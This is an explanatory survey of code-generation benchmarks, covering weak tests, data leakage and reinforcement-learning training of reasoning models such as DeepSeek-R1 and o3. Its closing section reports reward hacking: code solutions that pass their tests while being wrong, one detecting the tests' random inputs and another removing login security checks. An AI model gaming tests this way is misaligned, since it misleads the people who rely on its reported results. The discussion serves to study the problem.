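The last APPS result from a leading AI company seems to be from March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports 70.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 55.9% for the mid-sized Sonnet and 54.8% for the small Haiku. The paper does not state how many of the problems Anthropic used, or whether a program had to pass every test to count as correct.

Since then, APPS scores have come from research on smaller or older models. In the newest results, from September 2026, *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.3% for Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model. The researchers also used Qwen3-14B as the teacher to train two copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B to work together, one writing programs and the other writing tests. The trained pair solved 41.7%, more than its teacher, while an untrained pair solved 33.6% and a single untrained Qwen3-4B solved 29.0%. *ARIADNE*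 (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from May 2026, reports 44.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a system that searches among strategies, tests and repairs, but on only 150 APPS problems.

The table gives scores for whole benchmarks unless it states otherwise. "One chosen" means that the system wrote several programs and selected one.

| Date | Model and method | Fine-tuned on contest problems | Metric | APPS | CodeContests |
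|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | CodeT5 with CodeRL | Yes | pass@1 after revision | 2.7% | – |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 | No | pass@1 | 8.9% | 0.7% |
| July 2022 | code-davinci-002 with CodeT | No | One chosen from 50 (APPS) or 1,000 | 12.2% | 2.1% |
| December 2022 | Codex with Parsel | No | Any combination from 8 × 16 | 25.5% (competition level only) | – |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 | No | pass@1 | 22.3% | 5.8% |
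| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 with CodeChain | No | pass@1 after revision | 30.2% | 10.3% |
| October 2023 | GPT-3.5 with CodeChain and CodeT | No | One chosen after revision | 35.3% | 13.8% |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | No | pass@5 | – | 12% |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 with AlphaCodium | No | pass@5 after repair | – | 29% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Not stated | Not stated | 70.2% | – |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 with ARIADNE | No | pass@1 after search | 44.7% (150 problems) | 42.4% |
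| September 2026 | Qwen3-14B | No | One program | 36.3% | 16.7% |
| September 2026 | Two Qwen3-4B agents with MAS-OPD | Yes | One program after discussion | 41.7% | 20.0% |

("No" means that the researchers did no such fine-tuning. The companies that made the models may have trained them on contest problems.)

Only rows from the same study are safe to compare. For example, *CodeChain* lists code-davinci-002 at 10.2% on APPS, but the *CodeT* results come to 8.9%, probably because the Microsoft team had removed the example tests from the problem statements. Qwen3-4B solves 11.2% of CodeContests in tests by Zhong and colleagues and 26.3% in *CoRe-Code* (2026). Wei and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with three earlier multi-step methods, and it solved 12.7% to 18.0% of their APPS problems, a lower share than GPT-3.5 had solved in 2023 with no special method.

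*ReST-RL* (2025) tests models on 500 APPS problems and reports the test-case average, which is more generous than strict accuracy. A survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), lists GPT-4 with CodeChain at 61.5% on APPS, but that figure comes from only 20 problems, 14 of them introductory. Weighting the three difficulty levels as in the full test set would give about 52%, though this estimate is also unreliable because the sample has only three problems at each of the harder levels.

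No leading lab seems to have explained why it stopped reporting APPS. The best published score was 70%, so models still had room to improve. Labs may have dropped the benchmark because it was no longer useful for comparing rival models. Anthropic's table gives HumanEval scores for every model but no APPS scores for GPT-4 or Gemini. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* cited HumanEval as its measure of coding ability.

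APPS also has far fewer tests per problem than CodeContests, which is partly why Ridnik and colleagues chose CodeContests. The APPS problems and solutions have been public since 2021, so a new model may well have trained on them. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems and records their dates, so researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data.

APPS has instead become a source of training problems. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) uses APPS+, the cleaned-up version, for reinforcement learning and tests on HumanEval and MBPP. *CoMem* (October 2026) trains on APPS and tests on LiveCodeBench and an extended HumanEval.

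## How far the scores could be trusted: weak tests and leaked problems

The scores reported so far can be trusted only if a program that passes the hidden tests is correct and the model had not already seen the problem. Both assumptions often failed, to degrees that varied by benchmark and model.

### Problems with two or three tests

The 5,000 problems in the APPS test set have 21 hidden tests each on average, but 890 have only two and another 765 have three. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand every GPT-Neo program that had passed one of these problems. They found false positives, wrong programs that passed all the tests, in 8 of the 12 passes on two-test problems and 1 of the 6 on three-test problems. Excluding these nine reduces GPT-Neo's solved problems from 56 to 47 and its score from 1.12% to 0.94%.

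Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless put the false positive rate for two-test problems at under 1%. Their calculation is

8 / (890 − 4) = 0.9%

GPT-Neo correctly solved four of the 890 problems. Its programs for the other 886 were wrong, but eight of them passed the tests. The 0.9% is therefore the share of wrong programs that passed. Someone reading the score needs the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is 8 of 12, or 67%. The two figures differ so much because GPT-Neo solved so few problems that even eight false positives outnumbered its correct solutions. If a better model correctly solved 400 of the problems and the same 0.9% of its wrong programs passed, about four of its 404 passing programs would be false positives.

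The 0.9% also assumes one program per problem. If each wrong program has a 0.2% chance of passing a certain problem by luck, the formula used for pass@k gives an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 passes. Extra attempts hardly matter when the answer is a long number, because the chance per program is close to zero, but two tests do little to prevent lucky passes when the answer is YES or NO.

This may explain an odd result in *CodeRL*. These are its scores with critic sampling:

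| Measure | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1.86% | 0.75% |
| pass@5 | 4.95% | 2.84% |
| pass@200 | 10.43% | 10.80% |
| pass@1000 | 15.67% | 17.90% |
| One program chosen from 1,000 | 6.78% | 4.88% |

With enough attempts, the model seems to do better on competition problems than on the easier interview problems. Hendrycks and colleagues took the problems with only two tests mainly from Kattis, and put them in the test half because they were short of competition problems, so these problems are probably overrepresented at the competition level. About 22 extra false positives among the 179 competition problems counted as solved would be enough to reverse the order. The normal order returns when the system submits a single program, which has only one chance to pass by luck. A 1-billion-parameter AlphaCode model shows the same reversal at pass@1000, solving 5.24% of interview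 problems and 7.06% of competition problems.

This explanation is an inference, and confirming it would require checking CodeRL's passing programs. The difficulty labels might also be a cause. They come from several sites with different scales, so the competition level may contain some fairly easy problems that a model solves only after many attempts.

### AlphaCode's audit

To measure how weak the tests were, Li and colleagues randomly picked 50 problems per benchmark that their 1-billion-parameter model had passed, and read one passing program for each problem.

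| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests before the added tests | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

With a sample of only 50 programs, finding 30 wrong is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 45% to 74%. A problem with one wrong passing program may also have had a correct one among the rest, so the share of APPS problems wrongly counted as solved could be below 60%. Even so, the 2022 pass@1000 scores on APPS, including CodeRL's 20.98%, could easily be too high by a third or more.

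The low rate for CodeContests comes mainly from the added tests. Li and colleagues also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or added tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program could pass those by always printing YES, for example. But 21 of the 50 passing programs had the right logic and were too slow. AlphaCode's 34.2% on the validation problems would therefore probably have been much lower under Codeforces' own tests.

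### EvalPlus

Stronger tests also lowered the scores on HumanEval. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests for each task. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the task's reference solution and some of the existing tests, then asks it for inputs that might expose errors. It makes many variants of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

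In one task, the function must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that removes duplicates but does not keep the order. The order happened to come out right for the numbers in the original tests. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

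These are the scores with one program per task:

| Model | Original tests | EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% |

OpenAI had reported 67.0% for GPT-4, so the model version or the prompt probably differed. The new tests changed the ranking as well as the scores, and two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT now scored higher.

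With more attempts, weak tests inflated a weak model's score more and a strong model's score less. Under stricter tests, StableLM, a weak model, lost 4% of its score at pass@1, 17% at pass@10 and 25% at pass@100, while ChatGPT lost 10%, 7% and 3%. Given a hundred attempts, a strong model usually writes a correct program as well, so a wrong program that passes the weak tests doesn't change its score. A weak model often has no correct program among its attempts, so the wrong one raises its score. This was also true of the models of 2022 on APPS.

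Liu and colleagues also cut the new tests to 16 per task, chosen partly because they had caught other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small set, close to its score on the full set, so a few well-chosen tests can catch most of the wrong programs that several hundred would.

Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Of these, 10 had wrong logic, 5 mishandled special cases and 3 were too slow. One that checks dates rejects 31 December 1999 because it lacks a pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests revealed.

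Faulty tasks can also make a model look worse than it is. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs a set of tasks from real software projects. After one incomplete instruction was repaired, all five systems in the study solved a task that no system had solved before. The leading models now solve about 99% of the 642 repaired tasks.

### GPT-4 before and after its cutoff

A model that has memorized a solution can pass even good tests. In March 2023 Horace He, a member of the APPS team, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) also reports that GPT-4's performance dropped steeply on Codeforces problems published after September 2021, when its main training data ended.

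A drop like this could have another cause, such as a change in the style of the problems. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, therefore looked for a more specific sign of memorization in 8,116 Codeforces problems. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub and tested whether GPT-4 did better on problems with higher counts, after adjusting for difficulty. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%, but the count made no difference for later problems.

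The effect on Codeforces was small, since 4.5% higher odds turn a 50% chance into 51%. It was larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where the models had to answer without writing a program. The odds rose by 48% there, which turns a 50% chance into 60%. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff.

GPT-4's advantage on widely copied problems ended at the cutoff, which is hard to explain if those problems were just easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss. GitHub counts are only a rough guide to what was in the training data, so the regression is better evidence that leakage happened than of how much it raised the scores. GPT-4's pass rate also fell with difficulty on both sides of the cutoff, so it was not relying on memory alone.

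### LiveCodeBench

One remedy for leaked problems is to test each model only on problems newer than its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with 511 dated problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on LeetCode and AtCoder. It uses a model's release date if the developer has not stated a training cutoff. Scores for each month also show whether a model does suspiciously well on older problems.

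Some models scored lower on newer problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its first code models. Each month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so monthly scores are unreliable, but the version trained to follow instructions showed the same decline. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems from after its training cutoff. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

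GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models had no comparable drop, and all the models' scores were fairly steady on AtCoder. Leakage therefore varied too much between models and sites for a single correction to fit every score. StepCoder started from a smaller DeepSeek model that scored 29.2% on APPS+ before further training, and some of that score may have come from memory. StepCoder's gain over that score is less doubtful, because both results come from the same base model.

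Jain and colleagues found that some models did much better on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. One DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on the former, with EvalPlus's tests, but only 26.3% on the latter. Most models with such gaps were open ones that had received further training, probably on exercises much like HumanEval's. Dates alone would not reveal this problem, because a model can become good at a benchmark's type of question without having seen the questions themselves.

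LiveCodeBench guards against leaked problems better than against weak tests. It has an average of 17 tests per problem. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs to generate inputs. They also left out problems that were too hard for the models of the time. By 2026 the benchmark had become too easy. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) for 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% and the next six models were within 2.3 points. Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation.

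*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a way to turn existing benchmark problems into harder ones. On the variants made from LiveCodeBench's hard problems, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 94.8% to 49.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 83.7% to 23.2%. The variants were meant to be harder, so these drops are not evidence that the models had memorized the originals.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) is a benchmark that addresses both weaknesses. Its 584 problems come from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. The team collected each one during the contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online, and judged the models on the organizers' full tests. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard.

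| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 617 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

(The first four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer.)

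None of the 20 or so models solved a hard problem with one attempt, but more than 99.9% of human contestants can't solve these problems either. o4-mini-high was rated 2116, and by the Elo formula a contestant with that rating has at most a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated above 3000, so a score of zero is about what its rating would predict. The test also seems to have had only 71 easy and 71 medium problems, since all the percentages at those levels are multiples of 1/71.

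A team that included Olympiad medalists labelled each problem by the skills it requires. The models did best where a solver can combine well-known techniques, and worst where the solution depends on noticing something about the problem. In one problem of the second type, two players take turns painting over neighbouring cells in a row of red and blue cells, and the program must say who wins. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches with alternating colours. Once the solver has seen this and found a repeating pattern in the small cases, the program takes about twenty lines. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on problems about games and several other types that depend on such observations.

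Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made more mistakes than the people did in the idea behind the solution, but it was relatively good at writing the code. Its programs often failed even the example tests, which human contestants normally run before submitting.

Scores have risen a lot since then. GLM-5.2's 83.8% was an overall score on this benchmark, and Ficek and colleagues measured 78.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the same tests. But overall scores don't show how many hard problems a model solved, and they depend on which difficulty levels are included. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, gives results only for the easy and medium problems.

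### The gains that hold on new problems

The gains of 2022 to 2024 look much smaller on new contest problems with full tests. Codex had solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92%. Weak tests can't explain a difference of that size, so models had become much better at short exercises. But Sonnet's rating on LiveCodeBench Pro was 617. AlphaCode, using far more samples per problem, had reached about twice that rating on Codeforces.

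The reasoning models' gains are more trustworthy. Their advantage over GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench Pro is too large to come from weak tests, since every model's code was checked against the same tests. Leakage could have helped o4-mini-high a little, because OpenAI released it after Zheng and colleagues had assembled the problem set. Leakage is less likely to have helped o3-mini, an older model that still scored almost 1,200 points more than GPT-4o.

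Results on newer contests support the same conclusion. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports results on five ICPC contests held between September and November 2025, using the official tests and time and memory limits. Seed 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 73% of the problems within eight attempts and without running any code, enough for a gold medal in all five contests. Ficek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a single attempt, solved an average of 69.6% of the 2025 ICPC world finals problems over 1,000 runs. Both models came out after these contests, so some leakage is possible, and only entering a model in a contest while it is being held would rule that out completely.

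## From late 2024: models trained to reason at length

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Before answering, o1 reasons at length in writing, and can try a method, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI has published only an outline of how it trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1*.

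### Learning from groups of attempts

On a programming problem, one round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. Each is a long stretch of reasoning followed by a program.
2. A computer runs every program on the problem's tests.
3. Each attempt gets a reward, for example 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

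Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Training reinforces a line of reasoning only because a working program followed it.

CodeRL judged each program against a single baseline program. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges the attempts against one another. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If G attempts earn the rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

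A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes four attempts and only the first one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results would give these values:

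| Attempts that pass, out of four | Advantage of a passing attempt | Advantage of a failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a successful attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in its group succeed. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

Training then maximizes the average over the group of

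min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability the current model gives attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave that attempt when it wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between two limits. D is a penalty that measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets its weight. If q is the reference copy's probability for the attempt divided by the current model's, then D = q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

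At the start of an update every ρ_i is 1, and apart from the penalty the gradient is the average of A_i ∇ log P(attempt i). In the example, the passing attempt has a weight of 1.73 / 4 = +0.43 and each failing one has −0.14. CodeRL's gradient has the same form but uses the difference from the baseline instead of A_i. The limits on ρ_i come from PPO. DeepSeek set them far looser than the usual 20%. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, it set ε to 10, so the ratio could rise to 11. The lower limit was −9, which had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Smaller values of ε had cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, while larger ones risked unstable training.

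### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first applied the method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text but not fine-tuned on solved problems, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The questions covered mathematics, logic and code. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

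DeepSeek's coding questions included about 17,000 contest problems. Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish all their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate inputs, including some large enough to catch slow solutions. DeepSeek then dropped tests that correct human submissions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect submissions.

During training, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek says the model developed this behaviour without instruction, and the reward did not explicitly favour it. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both scores and answer length jumped at that point. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

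R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary fine-tuning of the base model, for comparison | 36.2% | 1134 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 1444 |
| R1, stage 1 | Base model imitates a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero solutions | 57.5% | 1534 |
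| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 1687 |
| R1, stage 3 | Base model imitates 800,000 examples, mostly correct solutions from stage 2 | 64.6% | 1746 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 2029 |

DeepSeek skipped imitation for R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out checking and false starts, would restrict what the model tried. R1-Zero's scores show that a strong base model can learn to reason without such examples, but not that the examples would have done harm, since DeepSeek did not train a matching model that imitated human solutions first. In stage 1, imitating R1-Zero's rewritten solutions lowered the score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 77.9% to 59.0%, but raised both scores on contest programming. DeepSeek concluded that its process needed both kinds of training.

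The base model may also have already learned some reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that its training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released a month before o1. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning. The test covered only mathematics, but it suggests that imitation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

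Leakage probably didn't inflate R1's LiveCodeBench score much, because the problems date from August 2024 to January 2025 and the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024. R1 solved all the easy problems, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones. Its Codeforces rating is less certain. DeepSeek calculated it from ten contests in Division 2, the easier division, using tests that experts wrote for it. Zheng and colleagues used the organizers' tests and rated R1 at 1442.

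### What had changed since CodeRL

CodeRL and R1-Zero rest on the same idea, but almost everything around it was different:

| | CodeRL, 2022 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 770 million parameters | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion in use for any one token |
| Imitation beforehand | Up to ten passes through human solutions | None |
| Longest attempt | 512 tokens, program only | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, mostly reasoning |
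| Reward | Four levels, from −1 to +1 | Correctness, plus a reward for format |
| Comparison | One baseline program | The average of 16 attempts |
| Critic | Yes, to divide the reward among tokens | None |
| Computation | About 8,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model | About 101,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning alone |

The evidence is strongest for the starting model. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialized in mathematics, also improved, so size can't be the whole explanation. Whether the model can already solve some of the problems seems to matter. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, roughly CodeT5's level on APPS, all 16 attempts in a group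 fail 72% of the time and the group is wasted. At 29%, StepCoder's starting point, that happens less than 1% of the time.

This also helps explain why CodeRL depended on imitation, which DeepSeek's base model did not need. Reinforcement learning alone had made CodeRL's model worse, and *CodeRL* attributes this to gradients that shrank towards zero.

The evidence that length matters is good but less direct. A limit of 512 tokens leaves room for a program and little else. Spending the extra tokens on more short answers doesn't work nearly as well, at least in mathematics. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. A model writing one long answer can go back and correct its mistakes, which it can't do across separate answers. But DeepSeek did not train R1-Zero with a 512-token limit, so there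 is no measure of how much of its gain depended on length.

Dropping the critic reduced the compute needed for training but probably didn't improve the results much. In CodeRL, the critic had raised pass@1 from 1.62% to 2.20%. PPO uses a different kind of critic, a value model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is very hard when the model may later revise what it has written. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek found that PPO with its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but did almost as well after it was adjusted to rely less on the value model's predictions. *CVeDRL* (2026), which trains a model to write unit tests, also found that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference.

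The amount of training probably mattered a lot. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, not including the base model, which cost far more. Ficek and colleagues used only 30 steps of GRPO and no imitation learning, and raised a 30-billion-parameter model's share of the IOI 2025 points only from 21.7% to 24.9%. None of these experiments compares CodeRL's four-level reward with a simple pass-or-fail reward.

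### OpenAI's o1 and o3 on Codeforces

OpenAI published its coding results in February 2025 in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The company simulated 12 Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all newer than the models' training data and open to the site's stronger contestants. Programs had to pass the complete tests within the usual time and memory limits, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of ten submissions passed.

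| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, without programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's best-known model without this training. OpenAI made o1-ioi for the IOI by giving o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The extra training added 134 points to o1's rating, and selecting among o1-ioi's programs added another 407.

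The paper presents o3 as no longer needing selection strategies designed by people, which is only partly true for the Codeforces rating. OpenAI drew 1,162 samples per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function to choose the ten submissions. The paper's appendix lists how many samples were correct for each of the 102 problems. Based on these counts, a single sample would have solved about 46 problems on average, and ten samples picked at random about 62. With the ranking, o3 solved 73. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct, and the first submission was one of them.

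OpenAI also had to make an assumption about time, because a model can work on every problem at once. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed submissions. On a large enough cluster, o3 would have earned a higher rating if its scores had reflected its actual speed.

OpenAI estimated that o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active contestants in the world. It solved three of the 24 problems rated 3000 or more. The best human contestants had solve rates above 85%, compared with 72% for o3.

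### The IOI with and without hand-built selection

O1-ioi competed in the 2024 IOI under the contestants' rules on time and submissions. Its selection procedure resembled AlphaCode's but was more elaborate:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and drew 10,000 programs for every subtask.
2. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs, and others to check that an input obeyed the rules of the subtask. The system kept 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75% of the checks.
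3. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs.
4. It scored the programs with a learned scoring function, and marked them down for failing the example tests or producing errors on the generated inputs. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. If a solved subtask was a special case of a harder one, it discarded programs for the harder one that disagreed with the known solution.

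| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with its selection procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, the 50 samples with the most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

The 213 points put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile of contestants, below the gold medal threshold of about 360. With 10,000 submissions it would have passed that threshold, so it had often written better programs than the ones selected for submission. The selection procedure recovered 57 of the roughly 206 points between the score from random selection and the score with 10,000 submissions.

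OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest, with about 1,000 samples per problem instead of 10,000 per subtask. This version of o3 was later than the one in the Codeforces test and had newer training data. OpenAI says the IOI took place after this version's training cutoff, and a search found none of the problems in the training set.

O3 may have been able to do without the machinery partly because it did similar checks within a single attempt. OpenAI had trained o1 to run code while reasoning, so that it could test a program and revise it before answering. When correctness was hard to verify, o3 also checked its fast programs against slow, simple ones. In OpenAI's example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters and used the slow program to list all possible answers for each. It then checked that the fast program gave the same first, middle and last answer.

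AlphaCode and CodeT had struggled to get reliable outputs for their extra tests. A brute-force program provides these outputs because it is fast enough to run on tiny inputs and simple enough that it is probably correct. OpenAI says that strategies like this emerged from reinforcement learning and that nobody programmed them. But human contestants use the same method, and o3's pretraining data very likely described it. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 when to use the method more than it taught the method itself.

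The results are strong evidence that training can replace much of the hand-designed selection. They don't separate the effect of o3's testing behaviour from its other improvements over o1, which included far more training.

### When the tests reward the wrong program

All of this training relies on the reward. DeepSeek avoided scoring reasoning tasks with a learned model because the model in training can find answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with the model it used to score helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. It therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

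Tests are harder to fool, but weak ones still reward wrong programs. If one of the wrong programs in the group of four passes, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that program's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.00, the same as the correct program's.

Random errors of this kind do surprisingly little damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and, with a fixed probability, reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, though with only a few runs per setting, the true loss could be nearly three points. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two points, and at 40% the loss was substantial. Training can tolerate these errors because the average advantage keeps the correct sign as long as the probability of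 reversal, p, is below one half. Reversing a group's results changes the sign of every advantage in it, so the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general measure, the share of correct programs that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong programs it accepts. For Plesner and colleagues' noise, this is also 1 − 2p. They summarize the paper's analysis as showing that errors mainly affect how fast a model learns, if the checker is right more often than chance.

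Real tests make a different kind of error. A weak test set accepts the same wrong program every time, so the mistakes don't average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same MBPP tasks, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about 105 generated ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points during training. They passed 2,821 programs that failed the generated tests, and close to half of these had real bugs. Yet the two versions of the model scored within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model does not seem to have learned to look for gaps in the tests. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and 400 training steps.

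Larger models have more ways to exploit a reward, especially as agents, which search through files and run commands in a real software project. Their reward usually depends on whether the project's tests pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing fix that behaved differently from the correct one for 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%. Some of those differences may be harmless. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from an open model's training data, all of which had passed their tests, and another model judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of these wrong solutions detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table, and another removed security checks from a login system.

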